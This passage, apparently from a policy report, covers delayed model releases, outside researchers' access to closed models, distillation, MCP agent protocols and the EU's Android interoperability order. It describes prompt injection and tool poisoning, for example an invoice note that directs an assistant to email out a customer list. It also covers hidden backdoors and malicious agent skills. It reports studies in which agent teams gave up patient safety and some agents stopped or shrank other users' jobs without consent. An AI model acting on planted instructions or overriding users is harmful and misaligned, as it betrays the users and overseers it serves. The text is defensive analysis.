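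Even these figures overstate how many systems a delay protects. The formula measures time from when defenders have a patch to install, but most of the 2,436 findings were still under embargo when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Makers of the affected software may have been working on private fixes, but many users would have had nothing to install for some or all of the two weeks. The formula also assumes that every system is eventually patched. If 10% never get a patch, as with some old medical equipment, and the half-life is 30 days, the 14-day delay protects 25% of systems and the 180-day delay protects 89%.

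Most of the benefit of delaying a release comes early. If the number of unpatched systems halves every 30 days, the first month of delay protects half of all systems and the sixth protects less than 2%. A two-week delay can therefore be worthwhile for software that updates itself, but it does little for software that volunteers maintain. A developer could instead publish the weights once, say, 90% of the serious flaws its testers reported have fixes that users can install. A fixed date is easier to announce, but it may arrive before those fixes are ready.

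### How restricted access fails

First, vetting leaves out people who need the model. Hugging Face had this problem when hosted models refused to analyse the attack on the company. Cornelißen mentions an open-source maintainer whose commercial model refused to analyse a flaw in their own program. Governments can also exclude people. In June 2026 the United States limited Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to its citizens, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. A German hospital could pass every security check and still lose access under such a rule.

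The number of people and organisations that need access makes this worse. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools. After its June expansion, Glasswing had places for about 200 organisations, at most 0.1% of that number. Anthropic also plans to expand its Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals use its models without some of the usual safeguards. The program can reach more people than Glasswing, but only those who apply in advance.

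Giving more organisations access makes a leak more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation has a 1% chance of letting an attacker use its access during the programme, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 39% with 50 organisations and about 87% with 200.

The harm from a leak depends on what is leaked. The developer can close a stolen account within minutes of noticing the theft. Stealing a model's weights is as irreversible as publishing them, but it doesn't give defenders a copy. A list of unrepaired flaws might be the most immediately useful thing to steal, because the thief wouldn't need a model to find them. On 22 May, Anthropic knew of 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported to the maintainers. Partners in such a programme should therefore protect their findings as carefully as their access to the model.

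Restricted access also favours large organisations. Anthropic estimates that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. There is a good argument for favouring such organisations when places are scarce, because one repair in widely shared software also protects many small users. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices, that would have let an attacker convincingly fake a bank's website. The fix protects everyone whose device receives it, including people outside Glasswing.

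Other benefits go only to partners. Mythos Preview helped one bank in the programme stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. A small bank outside the programme gets no such help, and nobody else is likely to search its in-house software for flaws.

Z.ai used this imbalance to argue for open release, saying that a few closed providers should not control advanced defensive tools. But part of its remedy doesn't require open weights. Its "Open Source Shield" scheme offers to audit selected open-source projects, and a company can do that with a model it keeps on its own servers, as Anthropic did when it scanned more than 1,000 projects. Published weights do more for organisations whose code or records must stay on their own systems, provided they can afford the hardware. The most compressed version of GLM-5.3 that Cornelißen lists is 217 gigabytes, far more than the memory of an ordinary office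 computer.

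## Setting access for outside researchers and developers

An outside researcher wants to find out what is wrong with a model, while a security team that joins a trusted access programme wants to use it. The researcher may need things no customer gets, such as a version that never refuses or the developer's own test results.

Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, write that outsiders notice risks that the developer's staff have overlooked and check the developer's claims. In May 2026, for example, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's account of the risks from automating its own research and found that the evidence in it did not adequately support the account's conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic's employees could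 have raised the same objections, but the public would probably not have heard them.

### Matching access to the work

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into three kinds. With black-box access, testers send questions and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals and lets testers fine-tune the model on their own data. White-box access adds full views of the activations, which are the numbers that pass through the model as it works, and the gradients, which show how a change to each weight would change the output. Developers can give even white-box access without releasing the weights, because testers can work through an API.

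| Access | Work that depends on it | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries to the public product | Finding wrong answers and ways past the safeguards | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| Queries before release, with filters and refusals off | Red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers | Rare behaviour and hidden triggers |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Estimating what a determined customer could bring out | Why the model behaves as it does |
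| Activations and gradients | Interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its outputs | Whether the company follows its own safety rules |
| Full weights | Independent replication, and changes the developer might not approve | How the developer trained and tested the model |
| Company records and interviews | Audits and checks on a company's claims | Anything the company leaves out of the records |

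Testers who have only the public product can mistake a model's refusal for a lack of ability. Query limits may also keep them from collecting enough answers for a reliable result. Developers can help by turning off the filters and showing testers the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers.

Rare behaviour is harder to find. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer with probability p each time someone asks. The number of attempts a tester needs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is:

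attempts needed ≈ 3 ÷ p

If p is one in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 attempts. If the developer also reveals the probability that the model gives each token, the tester can calculate p directly by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in that answer. This works only for an exact wording, and a model can phrase the same instructions in a huge number of ways, so testers still need to sample.

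Some flaws are hard to find by querying a model any realistic number of times. A backdoor is a hidden trigger, such as a phrase that switches a model to harmful behaviour, and a tester who doesn't know the phrase is unlikely to guess it. Charnock and colleagues write that backdoors would be very hard to detect with black-box access even if testers had the whole training dataset.

Testers also need time. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and the UK's AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, and even the lowest includes the 20 days. The middle level, which they think frontier companies could offer now, adds fine-tuning, token probabilities and a detailed description of the company's own tests. The highest level includes white-box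 access. As far as they knew in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried this on a closed model.

Deeper access carries risks for the developer. Testers can work out parts of a model's internal design from token probabilities, and an evaluator who reviews several companies might carry know-how from one to another. Other industries manage similar risks with temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and confidentiality agreements. These measures take staff time, but with them the middle level of access seems reasonable for any model that is much more capable than earlier ones.

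### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Tests of a model can't show whether its developer is careful. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its security, its decisions and the models it uses internally. They propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception. Nobody yet has the methods to reach the top two levels.

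METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is the best-known example of access to company records. It ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, internal surveys and documents about research that AI had done autonomously. METR also interviewed key staff about 15 times. Anthropic kept some particularly sensitive topics out of the interviews and in a few cases withheld relevant information.

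Downloadable weights would not have given METR most of this. Anthropic had published a speed-up of 1.7 times, and METR's estimate rose to 1.9 times when it included the unreleased models.

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The public wording was defensible, but a reader could easily have imagined a much lower number. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was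 low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the November assessment, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, but METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

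Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check.

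The safety reason is plausible, because a description of what speeds up AI research is useful to anyone doing it. But the same redactions protected Anthropic's business while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered. A regulator could read the full version without giving it to competitors. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest publishing redacted reports and giving complete ones to boards and, in some cases, regulators.

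A review without redactions is not necessarily more open than a redacted one. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing from it. They had worked only from the company's internal risk report, so they had less confidential information to reveal.

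Anthropic has since given METR better terms under a separate arrangement. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and its own practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may criticise these redactions in public without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have less favourable terms. SecureBio, for example, still needs approval to publish.

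Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the firms they examine. METR accepts no payment for its work, but AI companies give it free access and computing, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. An evaluator that depends on a company's invitation may still hesitate to offend it. Reviewing several companies at once reduces that dependence. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all provided their most capable internal models, along with the models' raw chains of thought.

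### Protecting testers who have no contract

Most researchers will never work at an AI company. For example, a graduate student who wants to know whether a chatbot will help someone stalk a former partner has to type the requests a stalker would type, which breaks the terms of use. The provider may detect the requests and close her account, and she may fear a lawsuit if she publishes.

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who test in good faith and follow stated rules. Harrington and Vermeulen examined six developers in 2024, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They found that researchers risked suspension, that few developers had adequate appeals, and that existing safe harbours might still leave enough legal risk to discourage research. They recommended broader legal protection, clear procedures for reporting flaws and a fast appeal for researchers who lose their accounts.

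In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still listed safe harbours among the steps that developers and policymakers needed to take. They want safe harbours to protect only people who follow established good practice, and they want to avoid a liability gap, in which someone causes real damage and nobody has to pay for it. For example, a rule might protect a student who tests with an invented victim and reports the result privately, but not one who uses a real person's address.

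A useful flaw report has to let someone else reproduce the problem, so it should name the exact model version and settings, give the prompts, and state how many attempts succeeded. Harrington and Vermeulen found that most developers did not make it clear enough when they had changed a model or its filters. If a tester later could not reproduce a flaw, the developer might have fixed it, or the tester might only have been using a different system. A report about an open-weight model also has to reach the companies that built on the model.

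Contracts protect the evaluators a company has chosen, but the company may choose people whose research suits it. Experts quoted by CNA raised this concern in October 2026. Harrington and Vermeulen, who had raised it in 2024, proposed an independent body to decide who gets access. The EU's Digital Services Act offers a partial model by letting researchers request data from very large online platforms to study systemic risks. Two research groups have used the Act to ask Microsoft for data on how the public uses its Copilot assistant.

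### Sharing safety tools

Outsiders also build safeguards that other people can use, such as guard models, which read requests and answers and flag the harmful ones. A small company that runs an open-weight model can download a guard model instead of developing its own filter. Casper and colleagues consider it very valuable to release such filters alongside open weights. A shared guard model helps honest businesses stop customers who try to misuse their services, but it can't stop a criminal who runs the open-weight model at home.

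Even honest businesses may switch one off if it raises too many false alarms. Take an invented guard model that catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the results for 100,000 requests are:

| | Requests | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | 999 |

About 91% of the guard model's flags are false, although it looks accurate by either measure alone. A business that blocks every flagged request will annoy about ten innocent customers for each harmful request it stops. It should test the guard model on a sample of its own traffic before adopting it. Download counts don't show whether businesses keep the guard model on or whether it works for their customers.

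One clear advantage of openly published defences is that other researchers can try to break them. Zloczower and colleagues exposed weaknesses in six tamper-resistance methods this way. If the methods had been secret, it might have taken real misuse to reveal them. But attackers can also study published tools, so a business shouldn't rely on a public filter alone.

Sharing can harm safety because people share models with the safeguards removed. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

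### Distillation

Of the drawbacks of giving outsiders access, closed developers complain most about distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but closed developers object when rivals do it without permission.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer.

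| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other answers, avoiding politically sensitive content |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning by agents, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers allegedly bought access through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through internet addresses, request data and, in some cases, information from other companies. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours.

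None of the three accused companies had replied publicly when TechInformed published its report. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee, according to Just Security. That adds some support, although both accusers compete with DeepSeek. Fortune (2026) asked where illicit distillation ends and standard industry practice begins. Using fake accounts and evading a regional ban are easier to condemn than training on another model's answers.

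Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so dangerous abilities spread without protection. The missing safeguards matter less if the copier publishes its weights, since users could remove any safeguards anyway. The larger danger is that distillation may shorten the capability lag and leave defenders less time to prepare. Anthropic says the Chinese developers' progress depends "in significant part" on such copying. It published the number of exchanges but no measurement of how much the models improved.

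The accused developers mostly needed large numbers of ordinary answers, which any paying customer can get. Closing research programmes would therefore do little to stop distillation. But deeper access could make each query more useful for training another model, because token probabilities show how a model ranked the alternatives it didn't choose, and raw chains of thought are good training material. Anthropic says that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning and that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers. Safety testers also want token probabilities and raw chains of thought for their tests.

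Defences against distillation can block researchers by mistake. Anthropic looks for repetitive prompts and high volume in a few subjects, but benchmark runs also fit that pattern. Finding one rare behaviour can take 30,000 attempts, a fifth of the exchanges Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek, so a study of five such behaviours would match DeepSeek's total. The fake accounts used for distillation averaged only about 700 exchanges each, so a per-account limit would be more likely to stop an honest researcher with one account than a reseller with thousands.

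Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, start-ups and security research programmes, because fraudsters often used these routes. Checking identity makes more sense than restricting everyone's queries, as long as students without a well-known employer can still pass. A developer can then give verified researchers higher limits, record what they do and close misused accounts.

### Which research needs the weights

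Outside researchers can do red-teaming, fine-tuning tests and most interpretability work on the developer's servers. Audits depend more on records than on weights. A closed developer that offered this access and the records, and let evaluators publish, could allow most of the outside scrutiny that people hope to get from open weights.

Some research, most clearly replication, still needs a copy of the model that the developer can't change or withdraw. The team that questioned the protective effect of filtered training data altered the weights of the original study's models. If those models had been available only through a company's API, the company could have refused the experiment or retired the models before anyone proposed it. Researchers also need real open-weight models to study how modified copies spread and how safeguards fail outside the developer's control. According to Casper and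 colleagues, the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier.

These studies don't always need the newest model. A closed developer could publish an older model's weights once equally capable open models were available, when the marginal risk would be small. But results from an old model may not hold for a more capable one, so evaluators would still need to repeat the most important experiments on the current model under the developer's supervision.

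## Connecting AI agents through common protocols

An AI agent needs a connection to other software to do tasks such as looking up an invoice or booking an appointment. Developers used to write each connection separately, so ten AI applications and 50 tools could need as many as 500. A protocol is an agreed set of rules for exchanging messages. If everyone follows the same protocol, each application and each tool needs only one connector, or 60 in all. The most common is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. MCP lets an agent use a tool made by people who have never heard of that agent, so it is possible that nobody has tested the two together.

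### One request through MCP

Suppose an office manager asks an AI assistant whether a customer, Baker Ltd, has paid its last invoice. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, describes the three parts of an MCP connection. The host is the AI application, the client is a connector inside it, and the server is a program that offers tools, in this case a search of the company's accounts. Under the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, the request goes roughly like this:

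1. The client asks the server which tools it offers.
2. The server returns a list. Each entry has a name, such as "find_invoices", a description in ordinary language, and the inputs the tool expects, here a customer's name.
3. The model reads the descriptions along with the manager's question and selects a tool.
4. The client sends the server a call with the tool's name and the input "Baker Ltd".
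5. The server searches the accounts and returns the result. The model reads it, then answers the manager or calls another tool.

The server can run on the manager's computer or on a remote one. Until July 2026, the client and server had to exchange details before the first call. According to Composio's *The MCP 2026-07-28 Update*, each message now carries the client's details, so any copy of the server can handle it.

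The official Model Context Protocol documentation recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but lets each application decide how to ask for approval.

### Handing a task to another agent

Google launched Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 so that agents from different companies could give one another whole tasks. If Baker's invoice is overdue, the manager's assistant might ask Baker's own agent for a payment plan. The assistant reads that agent's "agent card", a structured description of what the agent can do and how to reach it, and sends the task. Baker's agent works with its own tools and returns a proposal. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, no person has to broker the exchange. The first stable version, from March 2026, added signed agent cards. The assistant can use a signature to help check who issued a card, but not to predict how the agent will behave.

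The Agentic AI Foundation now hosts both protocols. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that manages shared software projects, set it up in December 2025 with contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block. A2A joined on 17 August 2026, when the foundation had grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250, according to AlgeriaTech. The two protocols still have separate steering committees, as Forkast notes. These committees set the rules, but anyone can publish a server that uses them.

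### How text becomes an instruction

In prompt injection, someone plants text in material an AI system reads, and the text makes the system act against its user's wishes. This is possible because a model reads both commands and data as text, whereas an ordinary program keeps them apart. A dishonest customer could write a note on an invoice telling any assistant that reads it to email out the customer list. In a variant called tool poisoning, the planted text is in a tool's description, which the model reads before calling any tool. Padilla traces several kinds of flaw to models treating both tool descriptions and retrieved content as trusted.

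A common protocol makes this worse because text from any connected system might trigger an action in any other. An assistant connected to n systems has n × (n − 1) such routes, which is 20 for five systems and 90 for ten.

Permissions that each seemed reasonable when granted can also create a risk in combination. An assistant that can only read email from strangers has nothing to leak except that email. If it can also open company files and send messages, a stranger might write an email that gets it to send out the files.

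EconoTimes' *Chainstack Breach May Have Exposed Customer Account Data* reports a related problem at the software company Chainstack, where an MCP server in a test environment required no login and had full administrator rights in that environment. The attacker later used stolen machine credentials to enter parts of the live system and a network key to reach the databases, then queried a database of real customers.

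Often no single party can see the whole chain of requests. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that 81 of the 119 servers they tested logged in to another service on the user's behalf. The company running that service sees a valid login but may not know which text prompted the request, and the user may see only the final answer. Some servers pass on the user's credential, so the server's actions appear in that service's logs as the user's.

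### What researchers found in public servers

Zhou and colleagues searched the internet for live servers and examined how they handled logins. In July 2026, Padilla tested live servers for a wider range of flaws. In *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), Kraishan scanned the source code of servers in the official public registry. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) reports the results of an earlier study of open-source servers.

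| Reported by | Sample | Login | Tool poisoning | Other results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling* | 1,899 open-source servers | No figure | 5.5% | 7.2% had general security flaws |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers | 40.6% required none | Not tested | All 119 servers tested in depth had a login flaw |
| Padilla | 414 live servers | 91.8% lacked OAuth | 11.4% | 68 flaws serious enough to report |
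| Kraishan | Code of 14,353 servers | About 6.8% were exposed without one | None found | About 7.6% had a high-severity flaw |

OAuth is a standard way to let one program act on an account in another without giving it the password. The two studies of live servers differ less on OAuth use than they appear to. Besides the servers with no authentication, another 29% of those in Zhou and colleagues' study used fixed keys or tokens, so about 70% lacked OAuth, compared with 92% in Padilla's. Many of the servers with no authentication probably pose little risk, since most of those in a random sample that Zhou and colleagues examined were tests or demonstrations. But one gave anyone who connected access to more than 5,000 internal business records, including customers' names and addresses.

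The figures for tool poisoning are harder to reconcile. Padilla's category also covers servers that change their tools during a session, and the count comes from automated tests. Kraishan's scanner detects only obvious hidden instructions and would miss disguised ones. Obvious poisoning is probably rare in the official registry, but these figures don't establish that 5% or 11% of servers are malicious.

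Kraishan also checked 294 of the scanner's warnings by hand and judged only 56% of them correct. The 7.6% in the table is adjusted for these errors; the unadjusted figure was 11.1%. A company that chose ten servers at random from this population would have about a 55% chance (1 − 0.924¹⁰) of getting at least one with a high-severity flaw. Choosing popular servers would not help much, since the number of stars users had given a project was almost unrelated to its number of warnings.

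A careful check before installation can also go out of date. Of 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 40.6% had changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers, and 370 had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's application can tell a routine move from a takeover. The registry doesn't record the tools' definitions, so it has no record of changes to what a tool does.

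Even official servers from large projects can be unsafe. Akamai's *One Is a Fluke, 3 Is a Pattern* reports flaws in three widely used servers, found in a review of about 300 official ones. One flaw scored 10.0 out of 10 for severity.

### Malicious add-ons

Agents can also load "skills", which are packages of instructions and files for doing a task. A user who installs a malicious skill lets its author instruct an agent that may already have access to passwords and files. The first known malicious MCP server, which stole emails, had appeared by September 2025, according to CERT.at's *Tageszusammenfassung* (2025).

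*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or about 0.16%. One actor was behind 54.1% of the malicious activity. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 malicious skills confirmed by hand on ClawHub, the main marketplace for the OpenClaw agent. The researchers did not have time to review everything their scanner had flagged, and they counted copies separately.

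Although malicious skills were rare overall, ClawHub's users faced a concentrated campaign. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes at least 1,184 malicious skills that investigators traced to twelve accounts in early February 2026, 677 of them to a single account. The attackers copied the names of popular skills and inflated download counts and ratings. They needed only one file and an account more than a week old to publish a skill. Checking publishers' identities would have made the campaign harder to run. Marketplaces can act once they know of a problem, as they did when they removed all 157 skills that researchers reported in the larger survey.

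### The break-in at Mittwald

In November 2026 the German web host Mittwald disclosed that an attacker had compromised 56 customer projects and gone unnoticed for eight days. *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attacker exploited a flaw in the MCP server that customers could use to manage their websites through AI assistants. It was unclear whether the flaw was in Mittwald's own code or in the shared open-source MCP software. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) says the attacker read customers' session tokens. Websites use these tokens to recognize users who have already logged in, so a thief who has one doesn't need the password.

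Mittwald believes the attacker used AI, but its only published evidence is how quickly the steps followed one another, and an ordinary script can also work fast. Neither account mentions prompt injection. The attacker attacked the server directly, as they might have done with any other badly protected web service.

### How a common standard can help

The first version of MCP did not require remote servers to have a login. Its maintainers have since tightened the rules four times (Dhamsania, 2026, *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*). If companies had used 500 private connectors instead, each pair would have had to make these improvements separately. But a new rule protects a server's users only after its operators adopt it, and Dhamsania warns that older servers may have fallen behind.

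A shared format also makes agents easier to supervise. Every MCP call names its tool and inputs the same way, so a company can route all calls through one checkpoint that records them and blocks forbidden tools. Since July 2026, the tool's name also appears in the message's header, the part that network equipment reads first. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) warns that an attacker might get past security controls by sending a header that doesn't match the rest of the message. The checkpoint should therefore verify that the two match.

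According to Akamai, the same update removed several old risks, including a way to hijack sessions, but it leaves developers responsible for more of the security. The update also introduced a formal policy for retiring old features (McCaffrey, 2026, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*). This should help, because attackers can keep using an unsafe feature for as long as servers support it.

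Shared code can spread flaws as widely as fixes. The security firm OX Security found that MCP's official code could let an attacker run commands on a server, and estimated that 200,000 servers were at risk, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*. Anthropic replied that this was expected behaviour, because a user has to approve the change that makes it possible, and that developers are responsible for securing their own code. This part of MCP is meant to start programs on command, so developers whose applications let strangers choose the command are partly to blame. But OX Security is right that thousands of developers won't each discover the danger. A safer default in the official code would protect many of them at once.

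Finally, common protocols make unsafe components easier to replace. If a company finds that its accounting server is badly protected, it can connect another one without rebuilding the assistant. For this reason, AlgeriaTech advises buyers to require support for both protocols. Stored data and staff habits can still make switching expensive.

### One agent compared with a team

Agents may work badly together even if every connection between them is secure. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared how one agent and a team of nine, a project manager and eight programmers, did the same jobs. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model, and the researchers repeated the experiment with five models.

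In one job, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers tested each program on 100 patient records, 28 of them from people with sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases, which meant at least 27 of the 28, and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Even treating only 27 sepsis patients would cost (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to trade one goal off against the other.

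The teams gave up more safety than the single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The difference was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 or less with two weaker models. In a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, the difference was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and was 12 to 17 points with the other models. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how capable the model is or how well it behaves alone.

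Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, and when they noticed harm they were less likely to fix it. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage in the sepsis job, but they explained the news job's results less well.

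Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was for the project manager to write down the safety requirements and make one agent responsible for them, with permission to change any file. A similar remedy worked in ten consulting tasks, where teams running on Opus 4.1 had written proposals that were less ethical than a single agent's.

### One agent for each user

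Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that work for different people and share something scarce. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and tested up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In each scenario they compared one agent that served everyone with a team in which each user had their own agent. These are the results for Claude Opus 5, as a share of the best possible outcome:

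| What the users shared | One agent for everyone | One agent per user, with messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An overnight computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for adding code before a release | 92% | 81% |
| A fully booked clinic's calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% |

In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The single agent met the request about twice as often as the teams.

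The teams failed in different ways. As groups sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. OpenAI's and Alibaba's agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, which Opus 5 never did. In the group bookings, the agent that completed the order had almost always received the special request but had it in view only 47% to 67% of the time.

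One fix for that last problem was a check in the MCP server that prevented the agent from completing an order until it had read its messages. When Paliskara and colleagues reran episodes in which Opus 5 teams had failed, 73% of the reruns met the request with the check and 46% did without it. In the clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate to 95%, higher than the single agent's.

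### What this means for agents from rival firms

Neither study connected agents from competing companies. The teams of agents in Srinivasan and colleagues' study shared a goal, and both studies report results for teams whose agents all ran on the same model. Mixing models might help if one detects problems that another misses, or cause more misunderstandings. The studies also did not include agents built to cheat the others, which a dishonest company might build.

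*Worse Together* suggests that a common protocol is not enough to make agents cooperate. Its agents could exchange messages and use the same tools, and they had no commercial secrets to protect.

The experiments don't show that one company's agent should serve everyone. Their single agent saw every user's request. Two firms negotiating a price could share that much only if they trusted the agent's operator, and both would then depend on that operator. A safety lead is also hard to arrange between competitors, since nobody has authority over both unless a contract grants it. A check in the shared server looks more practical, because whoever runs the calendar or booking system can apply it to every agent that connects.

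### A checklist for a secure connection

Before connecting an agent to an outside system, a company should:

1. Find out who publishes the server and what its tools can do, without relying on stars or download counts.
2. Record the approved version and address, as Kraishan recommends, and require new approval if either of them or a tool's description changes.
3. Give the agent its own login, with narrow permissions that expire soon.
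4. Require a person's approval before an agent that reads outside text can send data, spend money or delete anything.
5. Log every call with its user, tool and inputs, and agree with the other company on how to match the two sets of logs.
6. Name one person who is responsible for the whole chain and can stop it.
7. Practise disconnecting the server and cancelling its credentials.

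## Requiring interoperability by law on Android

A company that connects its products to outside agents can normally choose its partners and disconnect them. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, took much of that choice away from Google by ordering it to give rival AI assistants the same access to Android phones that Google's own assistant, Gemini, has. The Commission issued the order under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law for gatekeepers, which are large platform companies that the Commission has designated because other businesses depend on them to reach customers. Google has until 1 August 2027 to carry out most of the order, so there are no data yet on whether it makes phones safer or less safe.

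### The duty in Article 6(7)

Article 6(7) of the DMA requires a gatekeeper to give other companies' services free and effective access to the same operating system features that its own services use. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, by the economist Scott Morton (2026), explains that this matters for assistants because most people carry only one phone, so an assistant that works badly on that phone can't reach them. One of the paper's examples is AppSearch, an index of data that apps have stored on an Android phone. Only the phone's one default assistant can use it, so people who use Gemini as their default cannot give a rival the same view of their data.

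As an exception, the article lets a gatekeeper take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to protect the integrity of its system, if it can justify them. According to Wolters Kluwer's legal analysis *Keeping the Gate* (2026), the Commission interpreted this exception narrowly in a March 2025 decision on how other companies' devices connect to iPhones. It held that integrity did not cover security and privacy in general. It also held that Apple could not turn companies away for lack of trust, because outsiders can't verify whether a gatekeeper's distrust is justified.

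The Android order is a specification decision, in which the Commission sets out what a gatekeeper must do to comply. It is binding but carries no fine. If Google disobeys, the Commission can open a separate case and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue, or 20% for repeated breaches, as Hindustan Times' *Google Appeals EU Requests on Android AI Access, Search Data Sharing* reports.

### The 11 functions

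The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 functions that Google must open. Google may require certification for five of them.

| Function | What a rival assistant could do | May Google require certification? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long press on the home button | Open on top of whatever the user is looking at | No |
| Hotword detection | Respond to its own spoken name, even with the display off | No |
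| Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Google's on-device models | Use the small AI models already on the phone | No |
| Its own on-device models | Install and run other models on the phone's hardware | No |
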